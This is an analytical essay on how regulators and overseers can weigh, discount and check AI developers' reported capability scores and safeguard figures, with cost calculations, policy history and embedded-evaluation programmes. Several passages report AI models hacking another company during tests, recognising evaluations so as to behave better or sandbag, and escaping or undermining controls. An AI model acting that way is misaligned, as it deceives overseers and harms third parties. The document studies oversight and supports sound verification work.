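Two software projects then reported different results. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced on April 21 that Mythos Preview had helped it find 271 security flaws in a single release of the browser. An earlier search with Anthropic's help had found 22, according to Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox*. In May, Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data transfer program curl, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had found one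 flaw in curl. In a passage reposted on bubbles.town, he concludes that the hype was "primarily marketing" and says he saw no evidence that the model found flaws in a more advanced way than earlier tools.

Both results could come from the same model. If earlier tools had already found 95 of a program's 100 serious flaws, a perfect tool would find only five more. The number of new flaws depends on how many were left as well as on how good the tool is. Stenberg's evidence also covers only one project, and he never got access to the model himself, so he presumably had little chance to try other prompts or repeat the search. His result gives good reason not to expect hundreds of new flaws in every program, but it does little to undermine AISI's finding that the model was better than its predecessors.

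The Firefox total of 271 doesn't show how severe each flaw was, which an official would need to know to judge how dangerous the model was. Digital Citizen points out that Mozilla's official security notice for the release has 41 entries and credits only three to Claude, and it takes the rest of the 271 to be minor flaws, precautionary changes and bugs that attackers can't directly exploit. But one entry can cover several bugs, so the smaller numbers don't refute the total.

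Schneier's two positions are also compatible. On April 29, Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and deliver the fixes quickly. A reader can believe that a model finds hundreds of flaws and still doubt that a wave of attacks is imminent. Headlines that sort people into believers and sceptics obscure this distinction, so an overseer who relies on them will overestimate how much people doubt the figures.

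Some of the doubt was based on sound reasons that had recently become outdated. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that, only a few months earlier, open-source projects mostly knew AI-generated bug reports as "unwanted slop". Anyone could produce them with little effort, but maintainers had to spend hours finding out that they were wrong, so they had good reason to expect little from new ones. Mozilla changed its view after examining the new bugs and having to fix them.

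### Extreme claims that outsiders can check

A software flaw is relatively easy to believe in once somebody has the details, because they can check whether the program crashes. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors, partly because automatic tools can separate real ones from invented ones. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, every one was real. The model also can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so leaked answers aren't a worry as they are with ordinary benchmarks.

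Mathematical proofs have the same advantage. Taylor (2026), who established the US testing centre CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that outsiders could check. Taylor contrasts this with how poorly outsiders can check the systems themselves. A mathematician who verifies a proof doesn't need to trust OpenAI. But a correct proof doesn't reveal how many problems the system tried and failed to solve. If it solved 10 of 20 problems, its next attempt deserves much more confidence than if it solved 10 of 10,000.

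Safeguard figures have no equivalent of a proof, since a developer can only show that particular attacks didn't work.

### How officials have treated reassurance

The first prominent reassurance about Mythos Preview came from the financial industry. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that a group convened by the Bank of England met on April 22 to discuss such models and declared the sector "prepared". Banks have an obvious interest in saying this, though the Bank of England also took part in the meeting. The regulators evidently didn't consider the matter closed, since their joint statement three weeks later warned that firms that had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed.

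Ofcom, the communications regulator, linked to AISI's test in a letter to operators of essential services (*Ofcom letter to operators of an essential service*). The letter, signed by Black, said that Ofcom would contact the operators to review their progress and discuss whether they needed to do more.

Developers' reassurances became harder to accept over the summer, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies during tests. In one incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled its safeguards for that test, and Anthropic said its models had run without the monitoring it uses on public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who suggested that companies' published evaluations might not represent how they had actually used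 their models.

A published safeguard figure can therefore be accurate but apply to the wrong system. Suppose a developer's models attempt a million harmful actions in a year. Of these, 990,000 occur in public products, where safeguards stop 99.9% and 990 get through. The other 10,000 occur in internal tests with the safeguards off, and all of them get through. About 91% of the successful harmful actions then happen in the internal tests, which the published figure doesn't cover. An overseer who discounted the figure from 99.9% to 99% would still miss most of the danger.

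California's SB 53 leaves AI companies to assess their own models and publish the results. Ziosi et al.'s *Trust but Verify* (2026), led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes quickly, and says it also empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. By contrast, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, says the law has no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

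Both descriptions may be fair, since a state can have the authority to question a company's report but no routine for doing so. The Carnegie writers themselves say that California must strengthen its evaluation capacity and get enough information about serious incidents.

In September 2026, California passed two laws on auditors of AI systems. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. But according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws regulate who may perform an audit and don't require developers to be audited.

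Governor Gavin Newsom proposed further measures in November. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and for state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these are not yet law, and reports that the state's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

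These steps show falling trust in self-assessment, but they do not show that California had been too quick to believe the companies' safety figures. The state may have doubted the figures all along and acted when the incidents made new rules politically possible. The steps also do not show how much an official at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, would discount a reported refusal rate of 99.9%.

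### Telling disbelief from inaction

A lack of new rules does not show that officials disbelieve an extreme report, since they may believe it and consider the existing rules sufficient. The British financial authorities seem to have taken this view. They called the new models a "step-change in capability" but said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

In the United States, the obstacle is often a lack of staff or authority. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the federal testing centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned and has stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* gives $15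 million for the American centre and nearly $90 million for the British one. Delo also reports that no federal law requires developers to tell the government about dangerous capabilities or safety incidents.

The centre's silence about a developer's figure is therefore very weak evidence of what its staff think of it. They may not have tested the model, or may have tested it without publishing the result. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre now reports informally to the White House, and critics fear that its findings could be softened to suit the industry. If they are, even a published assessment might not give the evaluators' real estimate.

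The White House considered stronger checks after Mythos Preview. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes a plan, first reported by the New York Times in May, for officials to examine new models before release, though the review would not necessarily block a release. The next day, the testing centre announced new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By September, the administration's main public response to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control was a voluntary pact under which companies would police themselves. The administration has not said how it will monitor them.

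OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", which was at least partly against its own interest. It is difficult to tell from the pact whether officials believed this rating, because the pact responded to a run of incidents and covered several companies. An official could have supported it whether they fully accepted the rating or thought it was advertising.

Money alone wouldn't remove these limits. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. Some people who advise governments also move on quickly. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Test methods are also a problem. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they could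 miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Even a good test does not ensure that anyone will act on the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that outside testers need other tools to change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A developer may still release a model on schedule after an evaluator finds that a safeguard is much weaker than the developer claimed and an overseer fully accepts the finding.

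### Forecasts and the evidence on calibration

Officials rarely publish the probabilities they assign to a developer's claim, but experts do publish forecasts that can be checked against later results. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

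A doubling time of eight months implies 2.8-fold growth in capability over a year, compared with 5.9-fold for a doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI's estimates were too low twice in a row, even though it is one of the best-informed recipients of developers' claims and has its own test results going back to 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects experts' predictions about AI, also found that its median expert underestimates progress on benchmarks. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the median forecast was 14% and the score was 33%. The forecast and the score may cover different problems, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the 19-point gap.

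A forecast that is too low doesn't by itself show excessive disbelief, because a good report should correct most of the error. With the uncertainties in the earlier shrinkage example, an overseer who expected 14% and then read an honest score of 33% would estimate 29%. The greater danger is that she attributes such a surprising score to a broken test and dismisses the report entirely.

Officials acted within days on Mythos Preview, and their reaction doesn't show them discounting the developer's results. AISI's test later supported the claim that the model was a large step up. If anything, the joint statement in May gave the developer's claims slightly too much weight. But when an official reads an alarming report and quietly sets it aside, the press doesn't cover it, so well-documented cases will overrepresent officials who took a warning seriously.

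The evidence for miscalibration is therefore strongest for experts' forecasts, which have been too low, and much weaker for how people interpret developers' reports. None of the officials in these cases published numerical estimates both before and after seeing the developer's figure. The laboratory experiments used students and other volunteers, and the studies of banks and auditors measured whether reports were accurate rather than how much regulators believed them. No one has yet measured whether overseers of AI discount extreme figures too much or too little on average.

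## Deciding what to accept, what to mark down and what to check

Suppose that after making her corrections, an overseer still sees a 10% chance that a safeguard is seriously worse than its developer claims. Accepting the claim wrongly would cost 100, in whatever unit she likes, because attackers would get through. Restricting the model needlessly would cost 5, and a check that always gives the right answer would cost 2. The expected costs of her three options are:

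- accept: 0.10 × 100 = 10
- restrict: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- check, then do what the result calls for: 2

She should check, even though the safeguard is probably as good as the developer says. If p is the probability that the claim is seriously wrong, the expected loss is 100p from accepting the claim and 5(1 − p) from restricting the model. Checking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 2% and 60%. Below 2% she should accept the claim, and above 60% she should restrict the model without checking. If she couldn't check, she should restrict the model whenever p is above about 4.8%.

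### When a check can be wrong

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a check finds 80% of bad safeguards and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If the overseer follows its result, her expected cost is

2 + 100 × 0.2p + 5 × 0.1(1 − p)

| Quality of the check | Expected cost when p is 10% | Range of p in which checking is best |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 2 | 2% to 60% |
| Finds 80% of bad safeguards, flags 10% of good ones | 4.45 | 3.1% to 10.2% |
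| Finds 50% of bad safeguards, flags 10% of good ones | 7.45 | None |

With the middling check, the range narrows mostly at its upper end. An overseer who initially puts the chance of a bad safeguard at 20% would still put it at 5.3% after a clean result. That is above the 4.8% threshold for restricting the model, so the check would be wasted because she would restrict the model whatever it found.

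The figures here for how bad each mistake would be are invented, and a real overseer can only guess at hers. But she can usually say whether a wrong acceptance would be ten times or a thousand times as bad as a needless delay, and that is often enough to make the choice.

### Which reports to check

An overseer can't check every report, so she should start with those where a check would reduce her expected loss the most. A perfect check reduces it by 2.5 on the report above, where her best alternative has an expected loss of 4.5. On a report with a 30% chance of being wrong, the reduction is only 1.5, because she could restrict that model at an expected loss of 3.5. The reduction is largest for reports that she mostly believes but that are still slightly too risky to accept, and an evaluator's time is often better spent on these than on the most suspicious report.

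Economists call this problem costly verification. In Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), a lender can't see what a borrower's project earned but can pay to find out. If the lender must fix in advance which reports to check, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The lender checks only borrowers who say they earned too little to repay the agreed sum. Applied to danger scores, this means checking developers that report a score under the threshold, but not those that report a score over it and accept the duties that follow.

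She needn't check all of them if a developer loses enough by being caught. Suppose a developer gains $100 million from an understated score, and forfeits this gain and pays a fine if a check exposes it. Understating stops being profitable once the chance of a check reaches 100/(100 + fine), with the fine in millions. California's maximum of $1 million would require checks on 99% of such reports. A European fine of $600 million, the maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, would require checks on about 14%. (Lost reputation would lower both figures.)

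*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) deals with awarding a prize that several people want when only they know how much it would be worth to give it to them. The best rule names a favoured candidate, who gets the prize unchecked unless somebody else's claim, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a set level. In that case, whoever is awarding the prize checks the candidate with the highest claim after subtracting the cost. A government choosing one model for a sensitive contract could do the same, keeping its usual supplier unless a rival claimed to be much better and checking only a claim large enough to change its choice.

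### Who should choose the claim to check

A developer's report contains dozens of claims, and an overseer may have time to check only one. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested whether it matters who chooses which claim to check. They had 540 students at the University of Nottingham play 30 rounds of a card game. The sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and reported the numbers to the receiver. In one version, the hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted the hand, and the receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

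Receivers who saw neither card decided correctly 52% of the time, slightly worse than if they had rejected every hand. They were right 78% of the time when they could choose one card to look at and 77% when the sender chose the card, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Letting the sender choose did so little harm because senders showed their higher card 96% of the time, and in this game the higher card is very informative. About 73% of hands with a card of 7 or more were good, compared with 8% of the rest. A developer with 50 safety tests could show the best one and reveal almost nothing about the other 49, so the result is weak support for letting developers choose which results to report.

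Receivers who chose which claim to check picked the higher of the two only 65% of the time, seemingly because they were trying to catch liars by checking unpredictably. Burdea and colleagues calculate that these receivers would have done better to check the higher claim every time, and to accept only if the claim was true, the card was at least 7 and the sender claimed a good hand. Against the senders in the experiment, this rule would have been right 84.8% of the time, compared with 79.2% for checking at random and accepting any claimed good hand unless the check revealed a lie. An overseer can do the same by checking the claim that the developer's case depends on most and asking whether the confirmed part is strong enough by itself.

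The prospect of a check changed what senders claimed more than how often they lied. When the receiver could check a card, senders with bad hands still claimed good ones about four times in five. But they claimed a total of exactly 11 in 42% of these cases, compared with 22% when nobody could check. A receiver who checked at random would have raised her success rate from 79.2% to 82.0% by also rejecting claims of exactly 11. This is more evidence that a figure that only just passes a threshold deserves attention.

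### Why some checks should be random

An overseer who checks only high figures will never discover a danger that a developer has understated. Suppose she receives 100 danger assessments, 10 alarming and 90 reassuring, and 9 of the reassuring ones badly understate the danger. If she checks only the 10 alarming reports, she finds none of the 9. If she also checks 20 of the reassuring ones at random, she can expect to find 2 and has a 91% chance of finding at least one. She can also estimate how many she missed, which a hand-picked sample wouldn't allow.

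She should therefore spend most of her budget checking reports whose extreme figures would change what she does, and set aside a fixed share for checking a random sample of the rest, including reports she has no reason to doubt. Developers shouldn't know in advance which reports will be sampled. For the same reason, the engineers in the Gujarat trial rechecked a random fifth of readings without warning.

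### Checks from cheapest to most expensive

| Check | Rough effort | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for logs and run counts | Days | Selected runs, dropped items, grading errors | Attacks or prompts that nobody tried |
| Rerun of a random sample | Days, plus computing | Luck, selection, false figures | Faults in the test itself |
| Hidden test items | Weeks | Leaked answers, training aimed at the test | Weak elicitation |
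| Independent elicitation | A month or more | Hidden capabilities, missed kinds of attack | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Full audit | Months | Practices that contradict the company's claims | Whatever the company keeps from the auditor |

A document review can be quite thorough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. After the review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report. But a document reviewer still relies on the company to have run the right tests and kept honest records.

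A rerun should use the developer's own model version, harness and settings, so that any gap comes from luck, selection or a false figure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which works poorly for agents with tools. If an overseer changes both the harness and the questions, she won't know which change moved the score.

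An evaluator normally has to run her secret questions on the developer's computers, where the developer could read them and later train on them. Giving her the model instead would expose the developer's most valuable property. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing proprietary systems, argues that outside evaluation needs privacy for both sides. Until tools that provide this privacy are practical, an overseer should treat a question as no longer secret once she has asked it.

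### How much access an evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator with black-box access can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on her own data. White-box access gives her full access to the internals.

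Deeper access is particularly useful for checking extreme safeguard figures. A black-box tester needs thousands of requests to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. A tester who can see the model's probabilities may be able to estimate how close it came to complying with each request, and so learn more from fewer requests. Further training can also reveal a capability that the model's refusals had hidden.

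The paper combines these parts into three levels. The first, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update. For a significant jump in capability, Charnock and colleagues suggest the second level, which gives grey-box access and details of the developer's methods and sample sizes. They reserve the third, with white-box access and full internal reports, for step-changes or cases where the release decision depends on the result. An overseer who receives an extreme report could use these levels to specify the access and information she needs, although deeper access also increases the damage a leak could do.

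Evaluators usually get much less time than they need. The European Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days and got four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. A reassuring result from a four-day test is therefore weak evidence that a low danger score is right, though an alarming result can be quite strong evidence of danger.

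Audits also differ in how far they depend on the company's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels. They put the best of current practice at level 1, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. Level 2 involves more non-public information and a look at the whole company instead of a single system. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception, but the paper considers levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. Today's audits therefore can't exclude the possibility that a determined company is hiding something important. (Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate models and would benefit from more demand for audits.)

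Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If a developer changes its filter a week after an audit, the audited refusal rate applies only to the earlier version of the product.

### What the companies promised in September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could see runs being abandoned and variants being rejected, which would give an overseer much of the information she needs to correct the reported results.

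Anthropic began embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for access, reporting or funding. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing commercial ties of this kind.

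In October, Anthropic gave similar access to METR, which will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will examine the internals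 of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say this falls well short of the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The main complaint in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

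Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal weakens its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. An overseer should read what Apollo says about removals and refusals as closely as the findings, since it shows which parts of the developer's claim remain unchecked.

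### Why an independent figure also needs a discount

Outside evaluators have interests too. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with AI company employees. The field has a few dozen organisations, so a rule against all such ties would probably exclude most people who know how to do the work.

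Outside evaluators can also gain from alarming results. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that dramatic findings about a new model's capabilities attract media coverage, which pressures evaluators to look for them. An overseer can't assume that an outside evaluator's errors lean in one direction. She should ask the evaluator the same questions about runs, variants and exclusions that she asks the developer.

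Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a more serious problem because they may then behave better or hide what they can do. Suppose a model helps with 5% of real harmful requests but only 0.5% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of test requests. The developer will measure a failure rate of 1.4%. An outsider whose requests are equally recognisable will get the same figure and seem to confirm it, though the real rate is 5%. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends preserving models' readable reasoning, because evaluators have learned much of what they know about deliberate underperformance from it.

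### Whether anyone acts on a failed check

The opening calculation assumed that the overseer would act on whatever the check found. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* suggests that this often doesn't happen. Its researchers examined 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings counted in all, but only one case involved binding action.

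Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluator, so the true share of findings that went unanswered could be much lower than 86%. But taken literally, the figure shows how much the value of a check depends on the response to it. If 86% of bad safeguards stayed in use after a check exposed them, the expected cost of checking in the first example would be 2 + 0.10 × 0.86 × 100 = 10.6, which is more than the cost of accepting the claim unchecked. Before ordering an expensive check, an overseer should decide what she will do if the safeguard fails and establish whether she has the authority to do it.

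### A leap in a dangerous capability

Suppose a developer reports in a confidential filing that its new model solves 67% of a set of hacking tasks. The overseer expected about 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and her rules require stronger security for models that score above 50%.

A high score brings this developer extra duties and no publicity, so she assumes it tried slightly less hard than it could have to bring out the model's skill. She adds 3 points for this, which raises the score to 70. The logs aren't available yet, but the filing describes a single run with an error of about 5 points. If ordinary noise were the only source of error, she would shrink the 70 to 62.

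A result 40 points above expectation also makes her consider rarer explanations. She gives a real jump in capability a prior chance of 2%. She gives a broken test only 1%, because a developer that is hurt by a high score has good reason to look for a fault before filing the result. She again assumes that a jump could put the true value anywhere on the scale and that a broken test could give any score. After seeing the report, she gives a 56% chance to a real jump to around 70, a 28% chance to a broken test with the model at around 30, and a 16% chance to ordinary noise with the model at around 62. Her best estimate is 57.5, so her discount is 9.5 points.

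The estimate is only a little above the threshold of 50, but the true value has a 73% probability of exceeding it. Suppose ignoring a real danger means a loss of 100, needless security a loss of 5, and a conclusive check a loss of 2. The expected loss is then 73 for doing nothing, 1.4 for requiring the security, and 2 for checking first. She should require the security without waiting for a check.

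A cheaper check is still worthwhile. Suppose that asking for the logs and reading a sample of the model's solutions costs 0.2, detects nine in ten broken tests and never flags a sound one. If she finds a fault, the chance that the model is dangerous drops to about 2%, and she can pay for the conclusive check before deciding. If she finds none, she requires the security. The plan's expected cost is about 0.8.

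If the developer had announced the same 67% at a product launch, she might subtract 3 points for publicity and assume the usual 2% chance that the test is broken. Her estimate would then fall to about 52%, but the probability that the model is over the threshold would still be 71%, so doubts about the developer's motive shouldn't change what she does.

### A near-perfect refusal rate

Another developer reports that its model refused 999 of 1,000 harmful requests. The overseer requires a second layer of protection if more than 1% of such requests succeed.

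Chance is a minor concern here. Using the prior from the earlier zero-failure example (1%, weighted as 100 attempts), she estimates the rate at 2/1,100, or 0.18%. If the 1,000 requests were independent and typical of real attacks, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% would be about one in 5,000. She also thinks the developer is unlikely to have invented the count, because an employee could easily expose the lie.

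She worries more about attacks that the developer never tried. In her own judgement, there is a 10% chance that the test left out a common kind of attack, and she assumes that, if it did, 20% of real harmful requests would succeed. Her best estimate of the failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.18% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.2%. Almost all of her 2.1-point discount comes from the possibility of a missed attack, even though she thinks the test probably didn't miss one.

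The costs are the same as in the first example, but no check of a safeguard is conclusive. The best available test finds 80% of serious gaps and wrongly flags 10% of sound safeguards. At a 10% chance of a serious gap, running this test costs almost the same as adding a second layer immediately, so she asks for the logs first, which again costs 0.2.

| What she knows | Chance of a serious gap | Cost of accepting | Cost of a second layer | Cost of an outside test |
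|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the report | 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 4.45 |
| Logs show one run on a fixed, varied set of attacks | 4% | 4 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Logs show that the team fixed failures and reran the same requests | 20% | 20 | 4 | 6.4 |

With the better logs, she should order the outside test. If the safeguard passes, the chance of a serious gap falls to about 0.9% and she can accept the claim. If the test flags it, the chance rises to 25% and she should require the second layer. With the worse logs, she should require the second layer immediately. The logs are worth buying because the whole plan has an expected cost of about 3.75, compared with 4.45 for going straight to the outside test.

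The outside testers should concentrate on trying many different kinds of attack. If the developer left out a kind that works 20% of the time, 20 attempts at it have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas 20,000 more requests of the kinds the developer already tried would miss it.

### How an overseer can find her own bias

An overseer can measure whether she discounts extreme figures too much or too little. Before each check, she should write down the developer's figure, her own best estimate, how uncertain she is, and which result would benefit the developer. If she waits until she has seen the result, she will tend to remember having expected it. An institute could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of these notes, as Anthropic did for the flaws it kept secret, and release the notes later.

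She should then compare the discount she applied with the discount the check supported, separately for each kind of claim. The table shows an invented record of 40 checks. Each discount is the number of percentage points by which a result is moved towards her prior expectation.

| Kind of claim | Checks | Average discount applied | Average discount supported | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high capability score | 10 | 12 | 5 | 7 too much |
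| Moderate capability score | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 too much |
| Very low danger score | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 too little |
| Very high danger score | 10 | 8 | 3 | 5 too much |

She discounts high figures too much, whoever gains from them, and reassuring danger scores too little. These errors partly offset each other, so her average discount across all 40 checks is only 1.5 points too large, and she might wrongly conclude that she is well calibrated. If she responded to that average by discounting everything a little less, she would worsen her most dangerous error, her excessive trust in reassuring danger scores.

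Ten checks of each kind aren't many. If her individual errors vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of ten has a standard error of about 3 points. An average error of 7 points would then be fairly good evidence of bias, but 1 point would be no evidence.

For safeguards, she needs to record probabilities instead, because a few tenths of a point can matter so much. If she gives each of 30 safeguards a 10% chance of a serious gap, about three should turn out to have one. If good checks found none, she would have reason to think she is too suspicious, since this would happen only 4% of the time if her probabilities were right.

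The random sample matters here too. If she checks only the reports she discounted most, many will be ones she happened to discount too much, and she will seem more sceptical than she is. This is an example of the optimizer's curse. The check will also mislead her if outside evaluators routinely get less out of models than developers do, because their lower scores will make her discounts on capability figures look too small.

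A single office might need years to collect enough cases. The European AI Office, the state offices and the national testing institutes could learn faster by using the same form and pooling their records.
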